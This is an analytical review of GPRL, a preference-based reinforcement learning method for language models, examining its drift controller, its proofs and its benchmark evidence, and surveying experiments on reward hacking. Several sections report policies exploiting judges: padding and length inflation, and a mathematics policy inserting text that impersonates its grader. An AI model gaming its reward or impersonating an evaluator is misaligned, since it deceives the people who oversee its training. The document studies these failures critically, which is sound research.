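If three blocks start with equal shares of the variance, and one grows while the other two shrink equally, drift passes the default threshold of 0.20 when the growing block reaches about 64% of the variance.

Umer and colleagues reason that a policy exploiting one block will produce responses that differ mostly in that block. This is plausible early on, when only some responses in a group use the exploit. But if the policy learns to use it in every response, the differences disappear. For example, if one block favours long responses and the policy learns to write only long ones, the responses in a group will hardly differ in length, so that block's share of the variance will fall.

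Legitimate learning can also cause drift. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that variance naturally concentrates in whichever block the prompts reward, and that correcting too early removes useful signal. The threshold is a compromise because the monitor cannot distinguish learning from exploitation.

### The controller

While drift exceeds the threshold, the controller makes two changes. It gives each block a multiplier mₗ, which starts at 1 and scales the block's weight in step 5, and it raises the KL coefficient:

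mₗ ← mₗ × [ αₗ(0) / αₗ(t) ]^γ, rescaled so that the multipliers average 1
β ← the smaller of κ × β and β_max

Once drift is back at or below the threshold, both settings gradually return to their starting values:

mₗ ← δ × mₗ + (1 − δ)
β ← the larger of β₀ and δ × β

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ | 0.20 | Drift above this level triggers a correction |
| Exponent γ | 0.5 | Larger values change the block weights more |
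| KL multiplier κ | 1.5 | Each correction multiplies β by this number |
| KL coefficient β | 0.01 at the start, 0.20 at most | Larger values hold the policy closer to the reference model |
| Relaxation rate δ | 0.99 | Values closer to 1 make the return slower |

The next table applies one correction to three blocks that began with equal shares.

| Current shares of variance (%) | Drift | Multipliers after one correction |
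|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 0.15 | 1 / 1 / 1 (no correction) |
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 0.28 | 0.56 / 1.22 / 1.22 |
| 5 / 47.5 / 47.5 | 0.24 | 1.82 / 0.59 / 0.59 |

In the second row, normalisation has already stopped the first block's larger spread from giving it more influence. The controller then gives that block less influence than the others. With γ = 0.5, the first correction in effect divides each block a second time by the growth in its standard deviation.

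The last row shows what could happen if every response used the same exploit. The first block's share has collapsed, so the controller treats the block as neglected and nearly doubles its weight. If the block favoured long responses, this would strengthen the incentive to write them instead of weakening it, although the higher KL penalty would still slow the policy down.

Corrections build up much faster than they fade. Eight consecutive corrections raise β from 0.01 to its ceiling of 0.20, but β then takes about 300 updates to return to 0.01. If the shares stayed at 70%, 15% and 15% throughout the eight corrections, the first block's multiplier would fall to about 0.003, which practically removes the block from training. The policy changes only slightly at each update, so drift could well outlast several corrections. Umer and colleagues do not prove that the system settles, and they warn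 that poor settings could make drift oscillate.

### What the propositions establish

The paper's first proposition is that the advantages in a group add up to zero, in each block and overall. Any set of scores adds up to zero after subtracting the mean. GPM's block scores do so even before that, because they cancel in pairs within a group, as centred win rates do. The first two rows of the three-response example each add up to zero without adjustment.

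Dividing by the standard deviation in step 4 can change the average direction of the policy gradient, because the standard deviation depends on the sampled responses and each block has its own. A zero sum is therefore not enough to establish Umer and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient "stays unbiased".

The second proposition, on resistance to reward hacking, compares a balanced policy with one that exploits a single block, doing better there and worse in all the others. The exploiting policy has the lower total advantage if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. The proof subtracts one weighted sum from the other, so the result restates its condition and doesn't show that the condition usually holds.

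In a group of eight, GRPO limits any advantage to about 2.6. The same limit applies to each block in GPRL, which caps how much a response can gain by exploiting one block. But GPRL can still reinforce such a response. Suppose one response has advantages of 0 in all three blocks and another has 2, −0.5 and −0.5. With equal weights, the totals are 0 and 1, so GPRL reinforces the second response.

The controller responds to shares of variance and never checks the condition, although Umer and colleagues say that it intervenes whenever the condition fails. At the start of training, drift is zero by definition, even if the exploiting response has the highest advantage in its group.

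The paper presents this proposition as a formal separation from GRPO with a scalar reward, but the contrast depends on choosing a scalar reward that already ranks the exploiting response higher. A scalar reward equal to GPRL's weighted sum would rank the two responses as GPRL does. A fixed reward model could not match that sum in every group, because the sum depends on the other responses in the group, but a win rate used as GRPO's reward depends on them too. The difference is in how GPRL weights the blocks, and experiments would have to show whether that makes hacking less likely.

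With one block, GPRL is algebraically the same as GRPO with the average one-block score as the reward. The paper describes this reward as Bradley-Terry-style, but the score need not follow Bradley-Terry, since a single block can represent a cycle of preferences.

### Equal weights and unlabelled blocks

The abstract says that GPRL combines the blocks using "context-dependent eigenvalues", meaning the weights λₗ that GPM can compute from each prompt. But the settings for the main results list every weight as 1 and the part of GPM that reads the prompt as disabled, so those experiments did not test context-dependent weighting.

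With equal weights, GPRL cannot treat a block as more important for one prompt than for another. GPM can give a block larger raw scores on prompts where it matters more, but step 4 removes those differences. If one block measured safety, it would have the same weight for a request about medication as for a request for a limerick. The controller can later change that weight, but only for all prompts together.

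No block is guaranteed to measure a recognisable quality. In Zhang and colleagues' proof that GPM can represent any preferences, the blocks come from a matrix decomposition that does not use labels such as "helpful" or "safe". Umer and colleagues describe their three blocks as "roughly distinguishable" contrasts, such as helpfulness against verbosity and safety against directness, but report no test of those descriptions.

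Equal weights make the problem worse, because people's choices then cannot determine what the blocks are. Let p and q be a response's first two blocks, each a pair of numbers. For every response, replace them with

(p + q) / √2 and (p − q) / √2

This leaves the length of the vector unchanged. It also leaves the total score between any two responses unchanged, because the extra terms in the two new blocks cancel. Both versions of GPM therefore predict the same probability for every comparison, so no amount of preference data could show which one is right. Unequal weights would rule out this particular replacement.

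GPRL's advantages, however, depend on which version it uses. The scores in the three-response example are compatible with many vectors. For some of them, the replacement makes the two blocks almost identical, and the advantages change from −0.02, −0.05 and 0.07 to about 2.67, −2.15 and −0.52. Response 1 then has by far the highest advantage, although GPM's prediction for every pair does not change. The drift monitor has the same weakness because it measures the variance in each block.

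*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a similar limit for a related model, in which comparisons determine the underlying axes only up to certain rotations. Interpreting a block therefore requires evidence beyond pairwise choices. For example, a researcher could lengthen responses without changing their content and measure which block scores change.

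## How strong is the evidence for GPRL?

All the published evidence for GPRL comes from the paper that introduced it. Its main result is large: on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPRL scored 14.6 points higher than GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model. But the other baselines on that benchmark come from different training pipelines, the results have no error bars, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public code, no replication and no later paper that tests the algorithm. (The paper promises code at an address in its abstract, but the abstract contains no address.)

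### The experiments

Umer and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained Bradley-Terry models and GPMs with three blocks on Skywork-Reward, a collection of preference pairs, using base models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The policy then trained for three epochs, or passes over the data, on prompts from UltraFeedback, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-4-turbo judged the results on four benchmarks:

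| Benchmark | Prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 general requests | Win rate against GPT-4-turbo's responses |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses | Win rate against an older GPT-4 |
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations of more than one turn | Rating from 1 to 10 |
| WildBench | 1,024 requests from real users | Rating from 0 to 100, and a "reward" from −100 to 100 based on comparisons with three other models |

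AlpacaEval has two win rates. The raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model's response. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. It uses a logistic regression to separate the effect of length from that of quality, then predicts the win rate for responses of equal length (*SP^2DPO*, 2026).

### Results on the four benchmarks

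The next table gives AlpacaEval win rates in percent. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

| Method | Preference model | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 40.30 | 37.90 | 1837 |
| SimPO | None | 44.70 | 40.50 | 1825 |
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry, 8B | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1948 |
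| GPO | GPM, 2B | 37.74 | 48.25 | 2582 |
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry, 8B | 41.92 | 40.51 | 1893 |
| GPRL | GPM, 2B | 51.08 | 45.21 | 1699 |
| GPRL | GPM, 8B | 56.51 | 48.33 | 1600 |

GPRL leads GRPO by 14.6 points on the length-corrected win rate, but by only 7.8 on the raw win rate. The correction adds 8.2 points to GPRL's score and 1.4 to GRPO's because GPRL's responses are shorter. The correction is meant to reward brevity, but almost half of GPRL's lead depends on the regression used to make it. On the raw win rate, GPO with the smaller GPM does as well as GPRL, though its responses are much longer.

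The gaps on the other benchmarks are smaller:

| Method | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | WildBench rating | WildBench reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.9 | 7.90 | 35.90 | 8.16 |
| SimPO | 1.0 | 8.03 | 37.05 | 9.57 |
| SPPO, GPM 8B | 0.9 | 8.12 | 35.21 | 7.18 |
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry 8B | 0.8 | 7.69 | 35.41 | 8.62 |
| GPRL, GPM 8B | 1.3 | 8.33 | 37.98 | 11.15 |

On Arena-Hard's 500 queries, a score of 1.3% is six or seven wins, and SimPO's 1.0% is five. A difference of one or two wins is not evidence that either method is better. The scores are also strangely low. Umer and colleagues call the benchmark "Arena-Hard v2", name GPT-4-0314 as the reference model, and attribute the low scores to a weak base model. But *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists 22.3% for the same base model before any preference training, and 33.8% after SimPO, against the same reference model on an earlier version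 of Arena-Hard. Much harder queries, or a stronger reference model than the one named, could explain the drop to 1%.

MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, and Meng and colleagues found that it separates methods poorly, with small differences that may be random. GPRL beats SPPO on it by 0.21 points. Umer and colleagues also highlight a one-point gain in MT-Bench's coding category, which they link to emergent reasoning, but the benchmark has eight categories, so that gain comes from about ten conversations. WildBench is stronger evidence because it has more prompts and GPRL leads on both of its measures, though GPRL's rating is less than one point above SimPO's.

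### Where the baselines come from

Umer and colleagues write that every method starts from the same base model, so any difference in scores reflects the training signal. That follows only if the methods also share data and reward models. The paper's AlpacaEval table has eight rows for SPPO and GPO, each with two win rates and an average length, and all 24 figures are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published with GPM. These are evidently the earlier results, because training and sampling are random and new runs would not match to the second decimal place.

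The DPO and SimPO win rates also match those of Meng and colleagues. SimPO's average length matches too, but DPO's is 1837 in one paper and 1883 in the other, which may be a copying error. Reusing published results is common and saves computation, but here it affects the conclusion. Meng and colleagues got those figures by training on preference labels from PairRM, a small pairwise model. When they relabelled the same kind of data with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, both methods improved greatly. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports separate runs with ArmoRM labels and another variant of SimPO. All the results below use Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model.

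| Method | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 44.7 | 40.5 |
| DPO, ArmoRM labels | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| SimPO, ArmoRM labels | 53.7 | 47.5 |
| AlphaPO, ArmoRM labels | 53.0 | 47.6 |
| GPRL, 8B GPM | 56.5 | 48.3 |

With the better labels, GPRL's length-controlled lead over SimPO falls from 11.8 points to 2.8, and its raw lead falls below one point. *AlphaPO* reports that the choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. SimPO's scores also differ between separate runs. With ArmoRM labels, it scored 53.7 in one paper and 51.7 in the other. With the original labels, it scored 42.1 in *AlphaPO*, 44.0 in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), and 44.7 in the original SimPO paper. GPRL may still be better than SimPO, but the evidence for that is weak.

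Umer and colleagues knew of the stronger version. They use the result with ArmoRM labels when they compare GPRL with SimPO on another base model, Gemma-2-9B-it.

### GRPO as the control

The closest comparison is with GRPO using a Bradley-Terry reward model, which Umer and colleagues ran themselves with the same base model, prompts and preference data as GPRL. Sampling noise from 805 prompts could not plausibly produce a 14.6-point gap, so the two trained policies do differ on this benchmark. It is less clear whether Umer and colleagues ran GRPO well.

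One problem is that Umer and colleagues report GRPO's score after the third epoch, although they note that it had peaked earlier and then declined. Comparing the models' peak scores would be fairer, since a user would normally keep the best saved version of each, but they do not give GRPO's score for each epoch. They also list the same baseline at 43.18 instead of 41.92 in an appendix and do not explain the difference.

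Uneven tuning may also have favored GPRL over GRPO. Umer and colleagues tested several settings for GPRL and scored them on AlpacaEval, the benchmark used for the main result. The defaults are at or near the best values for the number of blocks, the group size and the drift threshold. Umer and colleagues describe no comparable search for GRPO. Meng and colleagues warn that insufficient tuning may have led earlier work to underestimate baselines.

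Results from elsewhere suggest that GRPO can do far better than 41.92% with a single score per response. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online GRPO with a scalar reward model brought Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 75.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPRL reached 58.27% from the same base model. The prompts and reward models differed, and the higher score may partly reflect reward hacking, so this does not prove that GRPO is the better algorithm. But it contradicts the idea that online training with a scalar reward has to stall near 42%.

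### Which parts of GPRL help

GPRL differs from the GRPO baseline in its preference model, its separate normalisation of blocks and its drift controller. The ablations change these one at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates after three epochs with 8-billion-parameter preference models.

| Configuration | Win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley-Terry | 41.92 | 1893 |
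| GPRL, 1 block | 44.21 | 1738 |
| GPRL, 2 blocks | 51.86 | 1671 |
| GPRL, 3 blocks (default) | 56.51 | 1600 |
| GPRL, 4 blocks | 56.18 | 1612 |
| GPRL, 6 blocks | 55.74 | 1648 |
| 3 blocks, shared normalisation | 52.34 | 2104 |
| 3 blocks, controller off | 52.84 | 1742 |

With one block, GPRL reduces to plain GRPO, and the controller never acts because that block always has 100% of the variance. This version scores 44.21%, only slightly above the Bradley-Terry baseline.

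Shared normalisation divides every block's scores by the same number, so the blocks keep their relative sizes. Apart from the controller, this is close to GRPO with the sum of the block scores as its reward. The shared version reached 52.34%, which is 10.4 points above the Bradley-Terry baseline, so most of GPRL's advantage remains without the separate normalisation that Umer and colleagues present as central to the method. Separate normalisation adds 4.2 points and shortens responses by about a quarter.

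No run uses three blocks while leaving out both separate normalisation and the controller. If the effects of those two components were additive, such a run would score about 49%, still seven points above Bradley-Terry. That would make the preference model the largest single source of the improvement.

Yet the preference models seem almost equally accurate. On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter GPM, also trained on Skywork data, scored 91.37% with one block and 91.86% with three, at most 1.3 points above Bradley-Terry. Replacing Bradley-Terry with the larger GPM lowered the length-controlled scores of SPPO and GPO. Umer and colleagues attribute the different outcome under GPRL to online training. Alternatively, RewardBench may miss differences that matter when all the responses come from one policy. Either way, a 12-point difference between the trained policies is surprising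 when the one-block and three-block models differ by only half a point in accuracy.

The gain from extra blocks is also weak evidence about cyclic preferences. Three blocks might help only because they provide three partly independent evaluations of each response. A baseline with three separately normalised scalar rewards would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The win rate rose with group size but barely changed beyond eight responses per prompt. It was 47.83% with two responses, 53.62% with four, 56.51% with eight and 56.74% with sixteen. In a group of two, each block indicates only which response ranks higher. A policy trained on three of these binary signals still scored almost six points higher than GRPO with eight responses and a Bradley-Terry reward, which is another reason to suspect that the baseline was poor.

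### The controller's unexplained benefit

Umer and colleagues trained for two more epochs to see whether the controller prevents a decline. The table gives length-controlled win rates after each epoch.

| GPM | Controller | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |
| 2 billion | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
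| 2 billion | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |

By the fifth epoch, scores are higher with the controller than without it, by 8.7 points with the larger GPM and 10.9 with the smaller one. Without the controller, scores decline steadily with both preference models, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

The main results come from the third epoch, which is harder to understand. Without the controller, drift at the end of that epoch was 0.11 with the larger GPM and 0.18 with the smaller one, both below the 0.20 threshold. If drift had stayed below the threshold until then, the controller would have had nothing to correct, and the runs with and without it should have differed only by chance, but they differ by 3.7 and 4.0 points.

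The threshold tests have the same problem:

| Threshold | Win rate (%) | Final drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 55.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 (default) | 56.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 55.62 | 0.08 |
| Controller off | 52.84 | 0.11 |

A threshold of 0.40 is nearly four times the final drift of the uncontrolled run, yet it raised the win rate by 2.8 points.

Brief spikes in drift could explain the puzzle. The monitor estimates drift from a small batch at each step, so its estimates may fluctuate, and a single correction takes about 40 updates to fade from the KL coefficient. But the paper reports drift only at the end of each run, and its plot of drift over time is a qualitative sketch.

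The other explanation is that scores vary by several points from one run to the next. The second-epoch results suggest this. With the larger GPM, the run without the controller was two points ahead, although its drift at that stage was only 0.04. If runs vary that much, the four-point effect of separate normalisation is uncertain too. With the smaller GPM, the run with shared normalisation and the run with the controller off have the same win rate, 47.13%, but different average lengths. That may be a coincidence or a copying error.

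The controller also matters less if the trainer can choose when to stop. With the larger GPM, the best score without the controller was 55.92%, less than one point below the best score with it. With the smaller GPM, the difference was 2.5 points. Stopping at the right time requires a reliable outside evaluation, which the controller is meant to make unnecessary. The controller both changes the block weights and strengthens the KL penalty, and Umer and colleagues do not report a run with only a stronger penalty, which would help to show whether tracking the blocks is worthwhile.

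### Tokens or characters?

Umer and colleagues report that GPRL's responses on AlpacaEval average 1,600 tokens, but training cut responses off at 512. A policy that never completed a longer response in training would be unlikely to average three times that limit when tested.

The unit is almost certainly characters. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 393 tokens on AlpacaEval 2.0. Meng and colleagues' model, with the same base and nearly the same win rate, averages 1883, with no unit stated. If that figure counts characters, there are about 4.8 characters per token, and GPRL's responses average roughly 330 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' table has the same "tokens" label, so the mistake may have come with the copied figures.

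The same method still writes the shortest responses after the unit is corrected, but the lengths must now be compared with a limit of about 2,450 characters (512 tokens). Responses that exceed the limit are cut off before the GPM scores them. This probably lowers their scores, so the limit itself discourages long answers. Three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues trained with GPM average more than 2,450 characters, and a policy trained under GPRL's limit would have had little chance to learn to write at such lengths. The limit may therefore partly explain why GPRL's responses are shorter than those models' responses. The ablation of normalisation is better evidence that the algorithm itself keeps responses short, because removing normalisation lengthened them from 1,600 to 2,104 characters with the other settings unchanged.

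### Other base models

An appendix applies GPRL to three more open models of similar size. The starting scores are published figures.

| Base model | Before training (%) | After GPRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6 | 56.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 | 58.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 74.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.4 | 63.79 |

GPRL improved all four models, so its benefit is not specific to one model. But the three additional models have no GRPO runs, and only one of them, Gemma, has a comparison with another method. Umer and colleagues report that GPRL scored 1.9 points higher on Gemma than SimPO, which scored 72.4%. SimPO reached 73.1% on the same model in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* and 73.7% in *AlphaPO*, which reduces GPRL's lead to 1.2 or 0.6 points.

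### What one judge and small models leave untested

Every result depends on the judgement of GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023 that also wrote AlpacaEval's reference responses. The length-controlled win rate corrects only for GPT-4-turbo's length bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how models exploited both length and style on the original leaderboard. Style can influence people too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that controlling for length and formatting changed the rankings in Chatbot Arena, which come from human votes. A policy that learned to produce formatting GPT-4-turbo favours could therefore score higher on all four benchmarks without giving better answers.

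The paper also has no separate tests of mathematics, factual knowledge or safety, and a model can get worse in these areas while its chat score rises. The released SimPO model that scored 53.7% on AlpacaEval was trained with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 57.4%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.7% to 54.9%. Halving the learning rate prevented nearly all of these losses but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 44.6%. GPRL used the same base model and peak learning rate. It may still have avoided the problem, because the same rate can have different effects in different algorithms, and Gemma lost almost nothing under SimPO. Running the standard tests on the GPRL-trained model would settle the question.

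All the policies have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Larger models may benefit less because they start closer to the judge's standard, or they may be better at exploiting a frozen 8-billion-parameter preference model. Human raters have not compared GPRL's responses with those of any other method. Meng and colleagues did get human judgments for SimPO by entering their Gemma model in Chatbot Arena, where users' votes ranked it 25th and the original model 36th.

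## Does training on comparisons prevent reward hacking?

Training on comparisons does not prevent reward hacking. A reward based on comparisons can limit how much a response gains from a judge's mistake, but the policy can still learn to exploit the mistake. In a controlled test on image generation, turning scores into win rates appeared to reduce hacking. In a preliminary test on mathematics, a pairwise reward led to faster hacking than judging each solution alone.

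In reward hacking, quality typically rises with the reward at first, then stalls or falls while the reward keeps climbing. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this pattern, also known as reward over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

### What a win rate changes

Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt. A, B and C are ordinary and almost equally good, while D is full of padding, which the judge wrongly favors. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes from three rewards: a Bradley-Terry score, the win rate calculated from the Bradley-Terry model's probabilities, and the win rate when each comparison counts only as a win or a loss.

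| Response | Score | Win rate | Advantage from score | Advantage from win rate | Advantage from wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.31 | −0.62 | −0.66 | −1.34 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.36 | −0.54 | −0.49 | 0.45 |
| D | 6.7 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.34 |

The case for win rates is clearest before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. D's score is 4.2 above the group mean, and a more heavily padded version that scored 12.7 would be 8.7 above it. D's win rate is only 0.5 above the mean and cannot go higher. The KL penalty also restrains the policy more reliably when the reward is a win rate. With β = 1, the best policy for the raw score would raise the odds of D over A by a factor of about 300 relative to the reference model. Win rates against a fixed opponent differ by at most 1, so they could raise those odds by a factor of at most 2.7.

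GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes most of this benefit, because D then gets an advantage of 1.73 whether it is computed from scores or win rates. Counting only wins and losses lowers D's advantage to 1.34 but exaggerates small differences. C beats A only 55% of the time, but C gets a positive advantage and A gets the lowest in the group. Win rates based on probabilities have the same problem when no response stands out. Without D, the other three responses have win rates of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54, which the division turns into advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

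D has the highest advantage under all three rewards, so training makes padding more common whichever one the trainer uses.

An opponent that changes with the policy can reduce reward hacking or make it worse. Once most responses contain padding, padding alone no longer wins comparisons, and other qualities matter more. But a response without padding now loses to almost all the others, so training does not reward removing it. Adding even more padding can also become effective again, because a slightly higher score raises the win rate much more against an equal opponent than against a much weaker one.

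### Less hacking in image generation

The most direct evidence in favour of win rates comes from *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with eight images per prompt. When the reward came from UnifiedReward, a model that scores one image at a time, the scores rose but the images became unnaturally dark. With a different scoring model, HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed around step 160.

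Their own method, Pref-GRPO, uses win rates from a separate model that compares two images. To isolate the effect of the win rate, they also kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores to win rates, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. In the table, UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images match their prompts, and the last column gives visual appeal ratings from a model not used in training.

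| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Wang and colleagues report that converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The scoring model stayed the same, so the win rate itself is the likely cause. But this conclusion rests on looking at example images. The gains on both prompt-matching benchmarks are less than one point and have no error bars. The supposedly hacked model also beats the untrained one in every column of the results table. The model trained on converted scores has a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained on the scores directly, which would be unexpected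 if it exploited UnifiedReward less. Most of Pref-GRPO's improvement comes from the pairwise model, since converting the scores accounts for only 0.7 points of its 5.8-point lead on UniGenBench.

Wang and colleagues blame the hacking on "illusory advantage", meaning that GRPO magnifies tiny gaps between the scores of similar images when it divides by their standard deviation. However, Pref-GRPO can also magnify small differences, because it divides win rates by their standard deviation. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are evenly spaced, however small the real differences. Converting scores to win rates does limit the effect of outliers. The top advantage in a group of eight can reach 2.65 with scores but only 1.53 with consistent wins and losses. This might explain the milder drift, but the experiment did not test it.

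Random errors in the comparisons also did little harm to Pref-GRPO. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, its UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92. The test did not cover systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for dark images.

The *Writing-Zero* experiments point the same way for text, but they changed the reward model along with the comparison scheme.

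### Faster hacking in mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) got the opposite result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

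In the baseline, the judge was given one solution at a time and classified its final answer as correct or incorrect. The policy soon learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such text, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

The pairwise version showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one the judge picked and 0 to the other. The policy hacked this reward faster than a baseline with the same number of judgements, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make an incorrect one less convincing. Kenton and colleagues conclude that comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which included things other than correctness.

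If each solution to a problem is independently correct with probability p, two solutions are both right or both wrong with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is at least one half, and it is 58% when p is 0.7. In those pairs, correctness cannot decide the winner, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as style or apparent confidence. A judge that evaluates each solution separately can accept both or reject both.

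This was a preliminary experiment. Kenton and colleagues presented the result only as a plotted curve and did not examine the pairwise solutions in detail. Each solution also faced only one opponent, so its reward was noisier than a win rate averaged over a group.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. In the image test, the conversion changed only the scale of the existing scores. In the mathematics test, the judge's task changed from deciding whether an answer was correct to choosing the better solution.

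### Longer responses with GPM

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that a more flexible preference model does not prevent reward hacking. They ran SPPO and GPO for three rounds with preference models of two sizes, which gives four settings for comparing GPM with Bradley-Terry. The table shows GPM's average lead over Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-turbo as judge.

| Round | Raw win rate (points) | Length-controlled win rate (points) | Response length (characters) |
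|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.9 | +0.3 | +142 |
| 2 | +2.8 | −1.6 | +227 |
| 3 | +2.8 | −3.2 | +628 |

GPM's small lead in length-controlled win rate became a deficit as its responses grew longer. By the third round, it trailed on that measure in all four settings but still led in raw win rate in each. The same was true when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

In three of the four settings, GPM's length-controlled win rate rose every round, though more slowly than Bradley-Terry's, so the policies were improving as well as writing more. The exception was GPO with the 8-billion-parameter GPM. In its last round, the average response grew from 2,115 to 3,249 characters, while the raw win rate fell from 42.8% to 41.5% and the length-controlled rate fell from 40.8% to 39.0%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, the raw rate rose from 60.4% to 67.5%, and the length-controlled rate rose by a smaller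 amount. Whether this run looks like reward hacking therefore depends on the judge.

Umer and colleagues attribute the growth in length to GPT-4-turbo's preference for long responses. But GPT-4-turbo was not used in the training, so the policy more likely learned to write longer responses from GPM, which may share that preference. Judging each pair in both orders would not help, since that corrects only position bias.

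These experiments compare two preference models. They don't test training on comparisons against training on scores, because SPPO and GPO also turned the Bradley-Terry scores into pairwise results. Training online does not prevent reward hacking either. GPRL's rewards come entirely from comparisons, yet its win rate fell by eight points between the second and fifth epochs when it used the larger GPM with its drift controller off. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that normalising each block amplifies any biases GPM already has.

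### Evolving penalties

If the judge's preferences are the problem, one remedy is to correct them during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their reward scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that training is reinforcing.
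2. It writes at most one new penalty, which describes the habit.
3. A smaller model checks every new response against all the active penalties.
4. Each penalty that applies lowers the response's reward by 0.5.
5. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

The method was tested with Bradley-Terry reward models on counselling conversations and short stories, by training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps. The benchmark scores below come from outside evaluations, and the last column shows the average reward-model score late in training.

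| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the policy earned higher rewards but finished with lower benchmark scores. About 60% of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story it wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Even its best scores, before they declined, were lower than the final scores of the policy trained with penalties.

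GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when another model, Kimi K3, graded it instead, the final gap was slightly larger (4.06 to 3.54).

The training runs did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so reward hacking can occur without the magnification that Wang and colleagues blame for it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs in which the preferred response avoided the habits they had found. The policy still exploited the new reward model, through mostly different habits.

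Dynalize has not been tested with comparisons, but a trainer could subtract the same penalties from a win rate. The weight of 0.5 would need adjusting, because it is half of a win rate's range. A penalty also has little effect if it is introduced after a habit has spread to nearly all responses. If every response in a group has the habit, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. When 60% of responses share a habit, almost every group of 16 includes at least one response without it. At 99%, only 15% of groups do.

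### Adding a critic

In debate, the main subject of Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge sees a critic's argument against each solution instead of a second solution. The policy also plays the critic, and is rewarded more in that role when the judge rejects the solution. Peak accuracy with debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate's accuracy then held up through further training, while the baseline's declined.

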